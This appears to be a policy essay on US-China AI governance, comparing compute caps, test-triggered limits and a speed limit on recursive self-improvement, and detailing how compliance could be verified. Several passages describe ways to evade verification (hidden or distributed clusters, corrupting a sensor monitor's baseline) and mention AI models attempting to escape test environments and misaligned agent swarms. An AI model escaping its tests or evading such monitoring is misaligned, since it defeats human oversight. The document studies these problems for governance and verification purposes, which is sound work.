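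Joint research also raises worries about the theft of know-how. In 2017 American patent officials identified more than 400 Chinese patents that were tied to projects under the Science and Technology Agreement and that China had commercialised without any commercial benefit to the United States. The Congressional Research Service also reports complaints from American companies that the Clean Energy Research Center helped China gain an advantage in electric vehicles. The patents show that the gains were uneven, but not that anyone stole the inventions, since the agreement allowed both sides to use joint research. It is also unclear how much the centre contributed to China's car industry, because the American participants shared little background technology.

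Supporters of cooperation reply that China now has more to teach. In 2023 Ford announced that it would license battery technology from the Chinese company CATL for a factory in Michigan. Beijing now also fears losing know-how, and in 2025 it restricted exports of some battery technology. An agreement that protects both sides equally would therefore be easier to justify in China than when nearly all the valuable technology was American.

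Surveillance is harder to resolve because the same system can serve a purpose that both governments support and one that many people would consider abusive. During the pandemic, Chinese cities used phone apps that gave each person a coloured health code, and a red code meant quarantine. In June 2022, officials in Zhengzhou gave red codes to more than 1,300 bank customers who had no sign of infection. Many had been trying to recover frozen savings, and some had planned to protest. The authorities later punished five officials.

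Beijing can point to those punishments as evidence that its system corrects abuses. It also says that each country should govern technology according to its own conditions, and often cites American intelligence agencies' mass collection of communications, which Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. Americans can answer that their courts and newspapers forced changes to that programme, and that people in China have much less power to challenge the state. This difference matters a great deal when a partner asks for data on named individuals. A joint health project could avoid this problem by using sewage samples or regional case counts, which cannot be used to stop a particular person from attending a protest.

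Control of speech causes similar trouble in education. Suppose the two countries built an AI tutor for schools in Africa. They could easily agree on how it should teach fractions, but not on what it should tell pupils about Taiwan or the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. China requires public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". The US government objects to Chinese censorship in AI models, although Trump has ordered federal agencies to buy only models that meet his administration's standard of ideological neutrality. The partners could limit the tutor to mathematics and basic science and leave history to local schools. The tutor would then omit some of the subjects in which pupils most need to hear more than one view, but it would still help children whose schools have no mathematics teacher.

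## Limits on pace: what would be slowed, when and by how much

A limit on pace, unlike joint work for public benefit, would require each government to stop its own companies from building systems they can build. In 2026 the heads of the leading American AI companies asked for such limits but disagreed about what to limit.

A government could restrict the training of new models, the use of existing models for AI research, or the release of finished models. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who backed the calls for a slowdown in September, thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding models would reduce misuse, but it would not slow recursive self-improvement, because a company can still use a model it withholds to build the next one.

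The two governments would also have to choose what triggers the limit, how long it lasts and who may lift it. A limit that starts immediately may block harmless systems, while one that starts only after there is evidence of danger may come too late. If either country can lift the limit alone, the other gets little more than advance notice. Requiring both to agree would prevent this, but it would also let either country keep the limit in place indefinitely.

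### A cap on training compute

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the strictest detailed design. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation whose researchers expect superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. Its rules depend on the size of a training run, measured by the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP).

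| Size of the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

Training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the compute the cap allows, and training gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, took about five times the limit. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another on that scale. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows at what scale a model becomes dangerous, and they think setting the cap too high would be a much worse mistake than setting it too low.

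The draft also forbids anyone to keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format commonly used for training. At half that rate, 16 chips would need about two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP and about four years to reach 10²⁴. A university group could therefore do small experiments without permission, and a single hidden cluster would take years to break the cap. But someone who secretly linked 50 such clusters could break it in a month, so the cap works only if inspectors can find the chips.

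Better algorithms would weaken the cap over time. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, then in two years a permitted run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP today, more than twice DeepSeek-R1's total. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research that advances AI towards superintelligence. This restriction is much harder to enforce than the limit on chips, because an algorithm can fit on a few pages.

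The agreement would phase in these rules. The authorities would have to locate existing chips, gather them in monitored facilities and track new ones from the factory. At first, inspectors would have permanent physical access to the chips. Tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could later reduce the number of inspections and allow a wider range of safe uses. An Executive Council, initially only the United States and China, would govern the agreement. The thresholds could change after the agreement took effect. The halt would last until superintelligence could be built safely, which might take decades.

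Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would give up useful AI and the American lead, and would impose costs on industry. They also accept that the political will for it does not exist. They think a deal between only the United States and China would hold for a couple of years before the next-closest developer caught up, so other countries would have to join. They mainly argue that even a 10% chance of extinction justifies these losses. A reader who accepts that figure could still prefer a limit that begins when specific evidence of danger appears.

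### A limit triggered by test results

Under a conditional limit, companies continue until a test shows a specified danger, then stop until they have adequate safeguards. OpenAI proposed a version on 30 November 2026. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want the laboratories to agree on how capable superintelligence may become and to require safeguards before each increase. The limits would rise as confidence in the safeguards grew.

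According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), OpenAI would base the steps mainly on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. If pᵢ is the probability a model gave to the word that actually came next at position i, its perplexity over N words is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ). A perplexity of 8 means that the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among eight equally likely words. To pass the first threshold, a company would mainly have to show that people could still monitor its models.

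Perplexity takes little compute to measure and improves fairly smoothly, so a company can predict when a model will reach a threshold. But it does not measure danger directly. Two models with the same perplexity can differ greatly in their ability to break into computers, because much of that ability comes from later training and from the tools a company gives them. American and Chinese companies would also need to use the same unpublished text, because a model trained mostly on English will predict Chinese less well, and to score it per character, because their models divide text into different units.

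Direct tests of dangerous behaviour avoid some of these problems but can miss rare events. If a model tries to escape its test environment in 2% of test runs, there is a 36% chance that 50 runs will show no escape attempt, and a 2% chance that 200 runs will show none. Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua University's institute for international AI governance, told a Hong Kong forum in early December that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it, The Free Press Journal reports.

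A conditional limit would stop the leading country first. Suppose American companies lead Chinese companies by seven months and reach a threshold that takes ten months of safety work to pass. The Chinese companies would reach it three months before the Americans could continue. If the Americans then shared their safeguards, as safety would require, both could continue at the same time, and the American lead would be gone. American officials may therefore resist conditional limits, even though these are the limits best tied to evidence.

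### A speed limit on recursive self-improvement

Amodei would slow recursive self-improvement rather than limit the size of training runs. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) outlines American legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and a broader requirement to pace the frontier. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes the last of these as safety thresholds that companies would have to meet before advancing their models further.

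The speed limit would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it to improve future ones, which would give people time to study it first. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost of commentary on the essay, adds that a qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, with an exemption for safety research, and may lengthen it.

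The wait might slow progress by less than its length suggests, because research would continue with the previous model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, simulated the rule using a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the simulation, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. If the delay kept growing in proportion to the wait, delaying superintelligence by a year would require waiting nearly six months after each model. These results depend on the forecasters' assumptions about how much AI speeds up research, which are very uncertain.

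A company could also weaken the rule by training one large model, waiting once, and then improving it through dozens of updates, each too small to count as a new model. The rule would need a threshold for accumulated changes, perhaps a fixed gain on an agreed set of tests since the last wait.

| | Compute cap | Conditional limit | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it restricts | Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and some research | Further training or release | Use of a new model to build its successors |
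| What triggers it | The agreement taking effect | A test result | Each new frontier model |
| How long it lasts | Until superintelligence is safe to build | Until safeguards are adequate | 60 to 90 days, unless extended |
| Who could lift it | The US-China council | A regulator or agreed testers | Nobody has to, as it expires |
| Effect on the American lead | Removes most of it | Shrinks it while the leader waits | Leaves it roughly unchanged |

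The last row assumes that both countries follow the same rule. If each waits 60 days after each model, a country seven months behind stays about seven months behind. This arrangement would be the easiest for Washington to accept and is the one Beijing has the least reason to like.

### How long a leader can slow down alone

Without an agreement, the leader can still slow down by itself for a while. Suppose both countries normally make one month of progress each month, and the leader is L months ahead. If the leader slows to a fraction s of its normal speed and the follower does not slow down, the gap shrinks by 1 − s months each month, so the lead lasts L/(1 − s) months.

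| Lead at the start | Leader stops | Leader at half speed | Leader at three-quarters speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 8 months | 16 months |
| 7 months | 7 months | 14 months | 28 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |

These figures overstate the benefit of slowing alone, because the danger begins when anyone builds a dangerous system. Suppose the leader at full speed would build such a system in 12 months, and the follower would build one in 16 months whatever the leader does. If the leader slowed to three-quarters speed, both would finish after 16 months. At half speed the leader would need 24 months, but the follower would still finish after 16. Slowing alone can therefore delay the first dangerous system by at most four months, the length of the lead.

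In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his first essay on the subject, Amodei (2026) hoped to gain "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. According to Freedom Bunker, he wrote in the second essay that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On his figures, the United States could gain at most a year by slowing alone, and would then reach those critical levels at the same time as China. Gaining two years would require China to slow down as well.

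The American lead lasts longer under a slowdown if Chinese developers learn from American releases. Suppose a share c of Chinese progress comes from studying American models and methods, and this part slows in step with American work. If American work slows to a fraction s of its original speed, Chinese work slows to (1 − c) + cs of its own, and a lead of L months lasts L/((1 − c)(1 − s)) months. If c is one half, a four-month lead at half speed lasts 16 months instead of eight. The longest delay the United States can achieve without falling behind is L/(1 − c), which in this example is eight months instead of four.

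The effect on China might be delayed, because a follower several months behind can still learn from models and methods that have already been released. If these kept China at full speed until it caught up, the American lead would disappear after eight months, as before. Chinese progress would slow only then, to three-quarters of its normal speed, still faster than the Americans' half speed. China would pull ahead, but more slowly than if it had learned nothing from American releases.

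American companies could reduce that learning by holding back releases, which would protect their lead better than slowing their research would. But it would also leave their most capable models in internal use, where the public knows least about them. Nobody has a good measurement of c. Chinese models trailed American ones by about seven months on average up to the end of 2025, which is consistent with heavy copying but also with the two countries advancing independently at the same rate.

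The calculation above also assumes that both sides normally move at the same speed, which may no longer be true. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times. If Chinese companies have no such boost, Anthropic could nearly halve its speed and still keep pace with them. If they have a similar boost, the calculation applies.

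### Who asked for what in 2026

On 4 June, Anthropic floated a global mechanism to slow or pause AI and pointed to treaties on intermediate-range missiles as a loose model, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The company's *When AI builds itself* reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. Anthropic conceded that a pause by one company would mostly hand leadership to whoever kept going, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*.

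More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies later signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which asked the US government to back international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Center for American Progress, *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, which was easier to do because it did not specify how pacing would work.

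On 12 September Amodei wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents would do. He feared that in six to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but that current models were well worth studying.

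Under his plan, each company would first admit outside evaluators. Companies in democracies would then agree on standards and limits with government support, and finally democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, reports that he listed four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. The third was a speed limit on AI self-improvement, modelled on the American-Soviet agreements that capped long-range missiles. The newspaper's commentator objected that satellites can count missiles but cannot show whether the AI in a data centre is training its successor or answering routine questions.

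Altman replied the same day, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports that he promised to admit evaluators too. Later that month OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, which it said put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Altman has also taken OpenAI employees through three pacing proposals the industry had discussed, according to The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*.

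Anthropic took its largest step with the November essay, when it postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 employees were moving to safety work. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if progress on safety was too slow. According to *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026), smaller research projects continued and will make up some of the lost time. Even if all work stopped for six weeks, that would use up only about a fifth of a seven-month lead.

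One company's delay mainly changes which American company leads, because other companies keep releasing models. Freedom Bunker counts four Gemini 4 models that Google released between mid-October and 18 November, and by early December OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, calls the latest frontier model.

Critics also distrust the people asking for limits. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unregulated race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself, especially when Anthropic is winning and preparing to sell shares. The company listed its shares on 19 November. The suspicion is reasonable, because a rule that slows everyone equally helps whoever is ahead. It supports giving a public body control of the limit, and Amodei himself now asks for a law. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, thinks Amodei's request is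 too weak. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence.

Amodei still regards a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises his reply to people who say China makes any slowdown impossible. Amodei argues that the United States has other ways to restrain China and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. That argument supports a modest slowdown, but not one that lasts longer than the US lead.

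Trump rejected the idea in September. He called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them, The New Indian Express reports. Altman replied indirectly, "But you could win the Nobel Peace Prize, tho", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Decades earlier, the economist George Stigler had addressed why industries seek regulation, arguing that they usually acquire it and shape it for their own benefit.

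### Whether China would refuse, or follow

Bessent gave the usual American objection on 8 September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Some Chinese statements support him. Alberto quotes Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, calling Amodei's appeal an attempt to "curb China's AI development". Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, said at the Hong Kong forum in December that "Development is paramount." According to The Free Press Journal, he argued that regulators should not restrain progress over any single worry and should focus on making systems trustworthy.

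Gong Ke told the same forum that evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI, not powerful figures with vested interests. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) had made a similar point in June, noting that Anthropic had reportedly filed for its share sale days before it called for a pause. Karpf raises the same doubts in the United States, so they do not show a specifically Chinese hostility to limits.

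Gao and Gong also left room for some restrictions. Gao would accept them for systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong compared AI with civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with innovation. Aviation regulators set a conditional limit by requiring a new airliner to be certified before it carries passengers. Neither man decides policy, but state media have hinted at something similar. According to the Center for American Progress, the state broadcaster called for distinguishing genuine security threats from technological competition in a post before the September talks, and raised "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm.

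The Chinese statements therefore support a narrower conclusion than Bessent's. China is very unlikely to accept a general slowdown that American companies propose and that preserves their lead, but it may be willing to discuss stopping particular systems if they produce particular test results. Neither government has publicly offered the other a mutual limit, so Bessent's prediction has not been publicly tested.

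The opposite argument, that China would follow an American example, also has some support. The state broadcaster's second condition was that the United States first prove its rules work on its own companies. An American law on frontier models would remove one of Beijing's stated objections. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who leads a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the United States would strongly influence China by honestly showing what its laboratories observe and how it responds.

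The forum in Hong Kong took place days after OpenAI and Anthropic had described their own pauses, but the Chinese speakers there did not propose to match them. They had little reason to, since the two companies had slowed down for a few weeks, others had kept releasing models, and the president had refused to slow anyone.

Leading by example has had mixed results in nuclear testing. In March 1958 Moscow announced that it would stop its tests, and by that November the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all stopped. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961. In August 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev again stopped Soviet tests and invited Washington to join him. The Reagan administration kept testing, and Moscow resumed in February 1987. A rival may follow when it already wants to stop, as all three governments partly did in 1958, but the Soviet example alone did not make Washington want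 to stop in 1985.

The US-China AI dialogue contains no commitment to slow down. Before it met in September, the Center for American Progress urged the two sides to define a "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing down, and to set up a working group on pace. The governments agreed on the incident channel and further talks but announced neither a definition nor a working group. Gao's exception would be a practical starting point for the definition, because a Chinese adviser has already accepted it in principle and OpenAI wants a similar condition, that people can still monitor a model. Negotiators would then have to specify which test result shows that a system is rewriting its own goals, and who would have the authority to stop its developer.

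## Verification: how each side could check the other

A government has little reason to accept a limit on AI development unless it can check whether its rival is complying. It needs to know that the rival's declared data centres are used only for permitted work, and that no large undeclared ones exist. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), divides each task in two. At declared data centres, inspectors would check that a company's account of its work is true, and then that the work is allowed. To rule out undeclared work, they would look for computing time that the account leaves unexplained, and for hidden data centres.

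A system of checks is about as good as its weakest check, because a cheat needs only one gap. Suppose inspectors have a 95% chance of spotting a false account and a 90% chance of spotting unexplained computing time, but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden data centre. A government that wanted to cheat would hide a data centre, and better checks at declared sites would not make inspectors more likely to find it.

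### Why the checks focus on compute

Building an AI model takes people, algorithms, data, electricity and chips. Algorithms and data take up almost no space, and electricity has many other uses. Advanced chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, that only three firms make the fast memory they need, and that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors would also have to watch Chinese factories, which make a growing share of Huawei's AI chips.

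Large chip clusters also need a lot of power. Suppose each chip, with its share of the cooling and networking, draws 1.5 kilowatts and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A training run of C operations on N chips then takes C/(N × 4 × 10¹⁴) seconds. The table compares a run of 10²⁶ operations, about 25 times the compute behind DeepSeek-R1, with one of 10²⁴, the cap in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues.

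| Chips | Power | Time for 10²⁶ operations | Time for 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 150 MW | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 15 MW | 290 days | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1.5 MW | 8 years | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.15 MW | 79 years | 290 days |

A 150-megawatt site uses as much electricity as roughly 120,000 American homes and is hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that searched satellite images and found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample, but none of the smaller ones. Cooling equipment accounts for much of the difference. A 10-megawatt data centre may occupy only 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large chillers, which are rare on buildings of that size. A cluster of 1,000 chips can use the same kind of air-cooled units as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Electricity records help less, because cryptocurrency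 mines and paper mills also draw steady power.

On these assumptions, a cluster just under 10 megawatts would have about 6,700 chips. It would need 14 months to perform 10²⁶ operations, but only about four days for 10²⁴. Satellites could therefore help a great deal in enforcing a high cap, but would be nearly useless for the much lower one that Scher and colleagues want.

Better algorithms make even a high cap harder to check. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, after two years the same 6,700 chips could match the result of today's 10²⁶ run in about seven weeks. Distributed computing also makes a cap harder to check, because fifteen clusters of that size, each too small for satellites to detect reliably, could match 100,000 chips in one place if slow connections between them did not hold them back.

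*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips instead of searching for secret buildings. Inspectors would record each new chip at the factory and confirm where it goes. If they missed none, they would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

That first search would be difficult. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI could name the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, but had located facilities that held only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. A tenth of these would be enough for the 29-day run in the table. They warn that their 10-megawatt figure rests on a single open-source analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. But they cannot rule out that a government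 could hide 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues describe six largely separate ways to check an agreement, which they call layers. The first three rely on equipment and the last three on people. Baker and colleagues assess how ready each layer is but give no date. Scher and Thiergart expected most technical methods to need years of research.

| Layer | What it observes | What the other side might learn | Readiness |
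|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The code and data that a chip uses | Potentially everything, unless the chip releases only test results | Basic versions exist, but secure ones probably need new chips |
| Network taps | Data moving between chips, or in and out of a data centre | Models and customers' data, unless the tap passes on only fingerprints | Mostly designs, though one type of add-on device might take under two years |
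| Physical sensors | Electric current, heat and similar signals | When chips are busy and roughly what they do | Tests on individual chips, with years of work left for whole data centres |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees know | Whatever an employee chooses to tell | Could start with little preparation |
| Interviews | Whether employees' accounts agree | Answers to an agreed list of questions | Could start with little preparation |
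| National intelligence | Messages, networks, human sources | Potentially anything, without permission | Already in use |

In the first layer, the chips themselves would produce evidence of how they are used. Secure boot allows a chip to run only approved basic software, which can sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a model. Confidential Computing lets two parties run an agreed program without showing each other their data, so inspectors could learn whether a model passed a test without seeing the model. The British AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic.

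Both features have a poor security record. Baker and colleagues report that a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's security modules in 2020, and that researchers found 55 flaws in Intel's and AMD's versions of these technologies in 2024. Manufacturers often cannot repair such flaws in chips they have already sold, and replacing four million Nvidia H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Each government would also have to trust chips from the other's suppliers. In July 2025 China's Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied the allegation, but Beijing would probably be just as suspicious of a chip designed to report on its owner.

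Separate devices avoid some of this trouble because engineers can design them for security alone and add them to chips already in use. A network tap copies the data that passes through a cable, and analysts check whether it matches the work the company declared. Manufacturers would have to redesign some of the hardware around chips for taps to capture all the traffic between them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler device for the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world.

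A device turns each message into a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the message but does not reveal its contents. The inspectors keep the hashes and the company keeps the messages. Later the inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the company has to produce the matching messages in a secure facility, where a computer repeats the declared work and compares the results. If a fraction f of the records is false, inspectors who check k records at random will find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ. If one record in a thousand were false, checking 3,200 records would give them a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

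A passive splitter in the optical fibre also sends the company a copy of everything the inspectors receive, so neither side has to trust the other's processors. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. The device is meant to stop the results of forbidden work from leaving the data centre unnoticed, but it would not stop a company from doing that work inside. It also works only if guards or cameras ensure that no other connection exists.

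The most encouraging experiment involves the third layer, physical sensors. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. Kimpson fitted a statistical model only to permitted work (idling and answering requests) and set it to flag anything that looked different. In a test, the monitor detected all 188 hidden bursts of training, some only five seconds long, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

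Two other teams had used examples to teach their programs to recognise when an operator is training an AI model. Kimpson reports that these programs were 97% and 98% accurate in ordinary conditions, but that one detected only 43% of training when the operator used a disguise not covered by its examples. Kimpson's approach needs no examples of cheating, so inspectors do not have to predict every disguise, but it needs a clean record of permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors are making that record, the monitor may learn to accept training, with no sign that anything is wrong. Inspectors can catch some of these failures by running training openly and checking that the alarm goes off.

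A real data centre would be much harder to monitor than Kimpson's setup, which used a single chip and a small model and did not test an operator who adapts to the detector. If 10,000 chips each produced a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would get more than 1,100 an hour. They would have to look for patterns across many chips instead of investigating each alarm, and nobody knows yet how well that works. Inspectors could also tell from the electric current what kind of work a chip is doing, but not its purpose, so sensors would be better for verifying a cap on training than a speed limit on self-improvement.

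The fourth layer depends on employees who report violations. Baker and colleagues suggest that employees could privately read parts of their employer's declaration and regularly meet inspectors in person, so that meeting one to report a violation would not stand out. Large projects have many potential witnesses. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to its first Gemini models. If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. For a secret team of 20 loyal people, it would be only 18%. Projects will also need fewer people as AI takes over more of the work.

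Chinese employees who gave information to inspectors would also be taking a large risk. China's counter-espionage law, which Beijing broadened in 2023, covers documents and data related to national security, and American secrecy laws could apply to workers on a government project. Both countries would have to exempt reports to inspectors from these laws, and workers would have to trust the exemption.

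The fifth layer is interviews, in which inspectors ask several employees about the same work and look for contradictions. The two governments can limit the questions to an agreed list, which protects trade secrets but also helps employees rehearse their answers. Intelligence agencies provide the sixth layer and need no permission from the other side. Their evidence is harder to use, because a government that publishes an intercepted message may lose its source, and other countries cannot easily check that the message is real.

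### Inspectors in place of unfinished technology

Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that is not ready. If a chip's location cannot yet be verified remotely, an inspector can check it in person. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of such methods, rates on-site inspection as "currently deployable" but notes that it is labour-intensive and does not provide continuous monitoring. Cameras can cover part of the time between visits.

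Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If 1% of the 100,000 chips at a declared site were missing, checking 300 randomly chosen positions would reveal at least one gap 95% of the time. Sampling would show whether the chips were present, but not what they were being used for.

Access to data centres also makes it possible to set simple physical limits on how the chips are used. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips. The chips in a group could communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with the rest of the data centre. The slow connections can carry a chatbot's replies but not the much larger flow of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors would have to check the cables but would not need to see any code. The groups could still run existing models, though some legitimate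 work would become slower or impossible.

The last resort described by Koopmanschap and Barten is to cut the power and confirm that it stays off. This is very reliable, but governments would be reluctant to agree to it for data centres that hospitals and banks also use. Better verification technology would therefore let more permitted work continue, as well as save inspectors' time.

### What nuclear inspectors could do

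The United States and the Soviet Union allowed inspections on their own territory while still aiming nuclear weapons at each other. In December 1987 they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The treaty let each side inspect the other for 13 years. Inspectors first counted the declared missiles, then watched their destruction and confirmed that the bases had closed. Each side could also make 20 short-notice visits a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and ten a year for the last five. Each could keep up to 30 inspectors living outside one of the other's missile plants, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah, to check what left the plant.

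By mid-1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of that year limited long-range weapons and provided for about a dozen kinds of inspection. New START, which took effect in 2011, allowed only two kinds, with 18 visits a year. American and Russian teams made 328 visits before the pandemic stopped them in March 2020. Russia refused to let them resume in 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty the next year.

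Both sides could tolerate these visits because they had equal inspection rights and inspectors could check only a narrow set of facts. Under New START, an inspector could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid their shape. Escorts from the host country stayed with the inspectors throughout. Both governments also had satellites, so they did not depend on inspections alone.

The Reagan administration demanded the right to inspect any suspicious site, but retreated in 1987 when Moscow seemed willing to agree, partly because American officials did not want Soviet inspectors in defence factories and intelligence facilities. American AI companies would probably react the same way to Chinese inspectors.

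Limits on AI are harder to verify than limits on missiles. The INF Treaty banned a whole class of missile, so an inspector who found one had found a violation. The same AI chip can do both permitted and forbidden work, so finding one does not prove a violation. Unlike a missile, a finished model can also be copied onto a few storage drives, and destroying the original does not get rid of the copies.

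Inspectors would also have less time to catch a violation. Building a secret missile force takes years, so a few surprise visits a year had a fair chance of catching it. In the example above, 100,000 chips could complete a forbidden run in 29 days, between two inspections. Slow detection also makes cheating more tempting. An AI agreement would therefore need something closer to the permanent monitoring at Votkinsk and Magna than to the 18 annual visits of New START.

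Private companies own most of the relevant equipment, but this is a smaller obstacle than it seems because international inspectors already visit commercial chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. A 1998 US law lets officials obtain a warrant if a company refuses to admit the inspectors.

### China's record with inspectors

China has accepted inspections in several fields, although it has been much more open about chemical plants than about nuclear weapons. It has received several hundred inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 2002 it became the first of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to bring an additional protocol with the International Atomic Energy Agency into force, but the agency's rights in these states are much weaker than elsewhere. In a 1997 agreement with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan, China limited its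 forces near their shared borders and accepted mutual inspections.

China does not publish the size of its nuclear arsenal and has never accepted limits on it. Chinese officials have long argued that transparency favours the stronger side, because a small arsenal is safer when the enemy does not know where it is. China stopped reporting its civilian plutonium stocks to the International Atomic Energy Agency after 2017, and in July 2024 it suspended arms control talks with the United States because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. If China has fewer AI chips than the United States believes, its leaders could have the same reason to keep the number secret.

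The investigation of Covid-19's origins set a bad precedent for inspections. Chinese authorities let in a team organised by the World Health Organization in early 2021 but did not give it the raw data it asked for on the first known patients. That July, Beijing rejected a plan for further research that included audits of laboratories in Wuhan. An inspection after a suspected AI accident would raise the same fear of blame.

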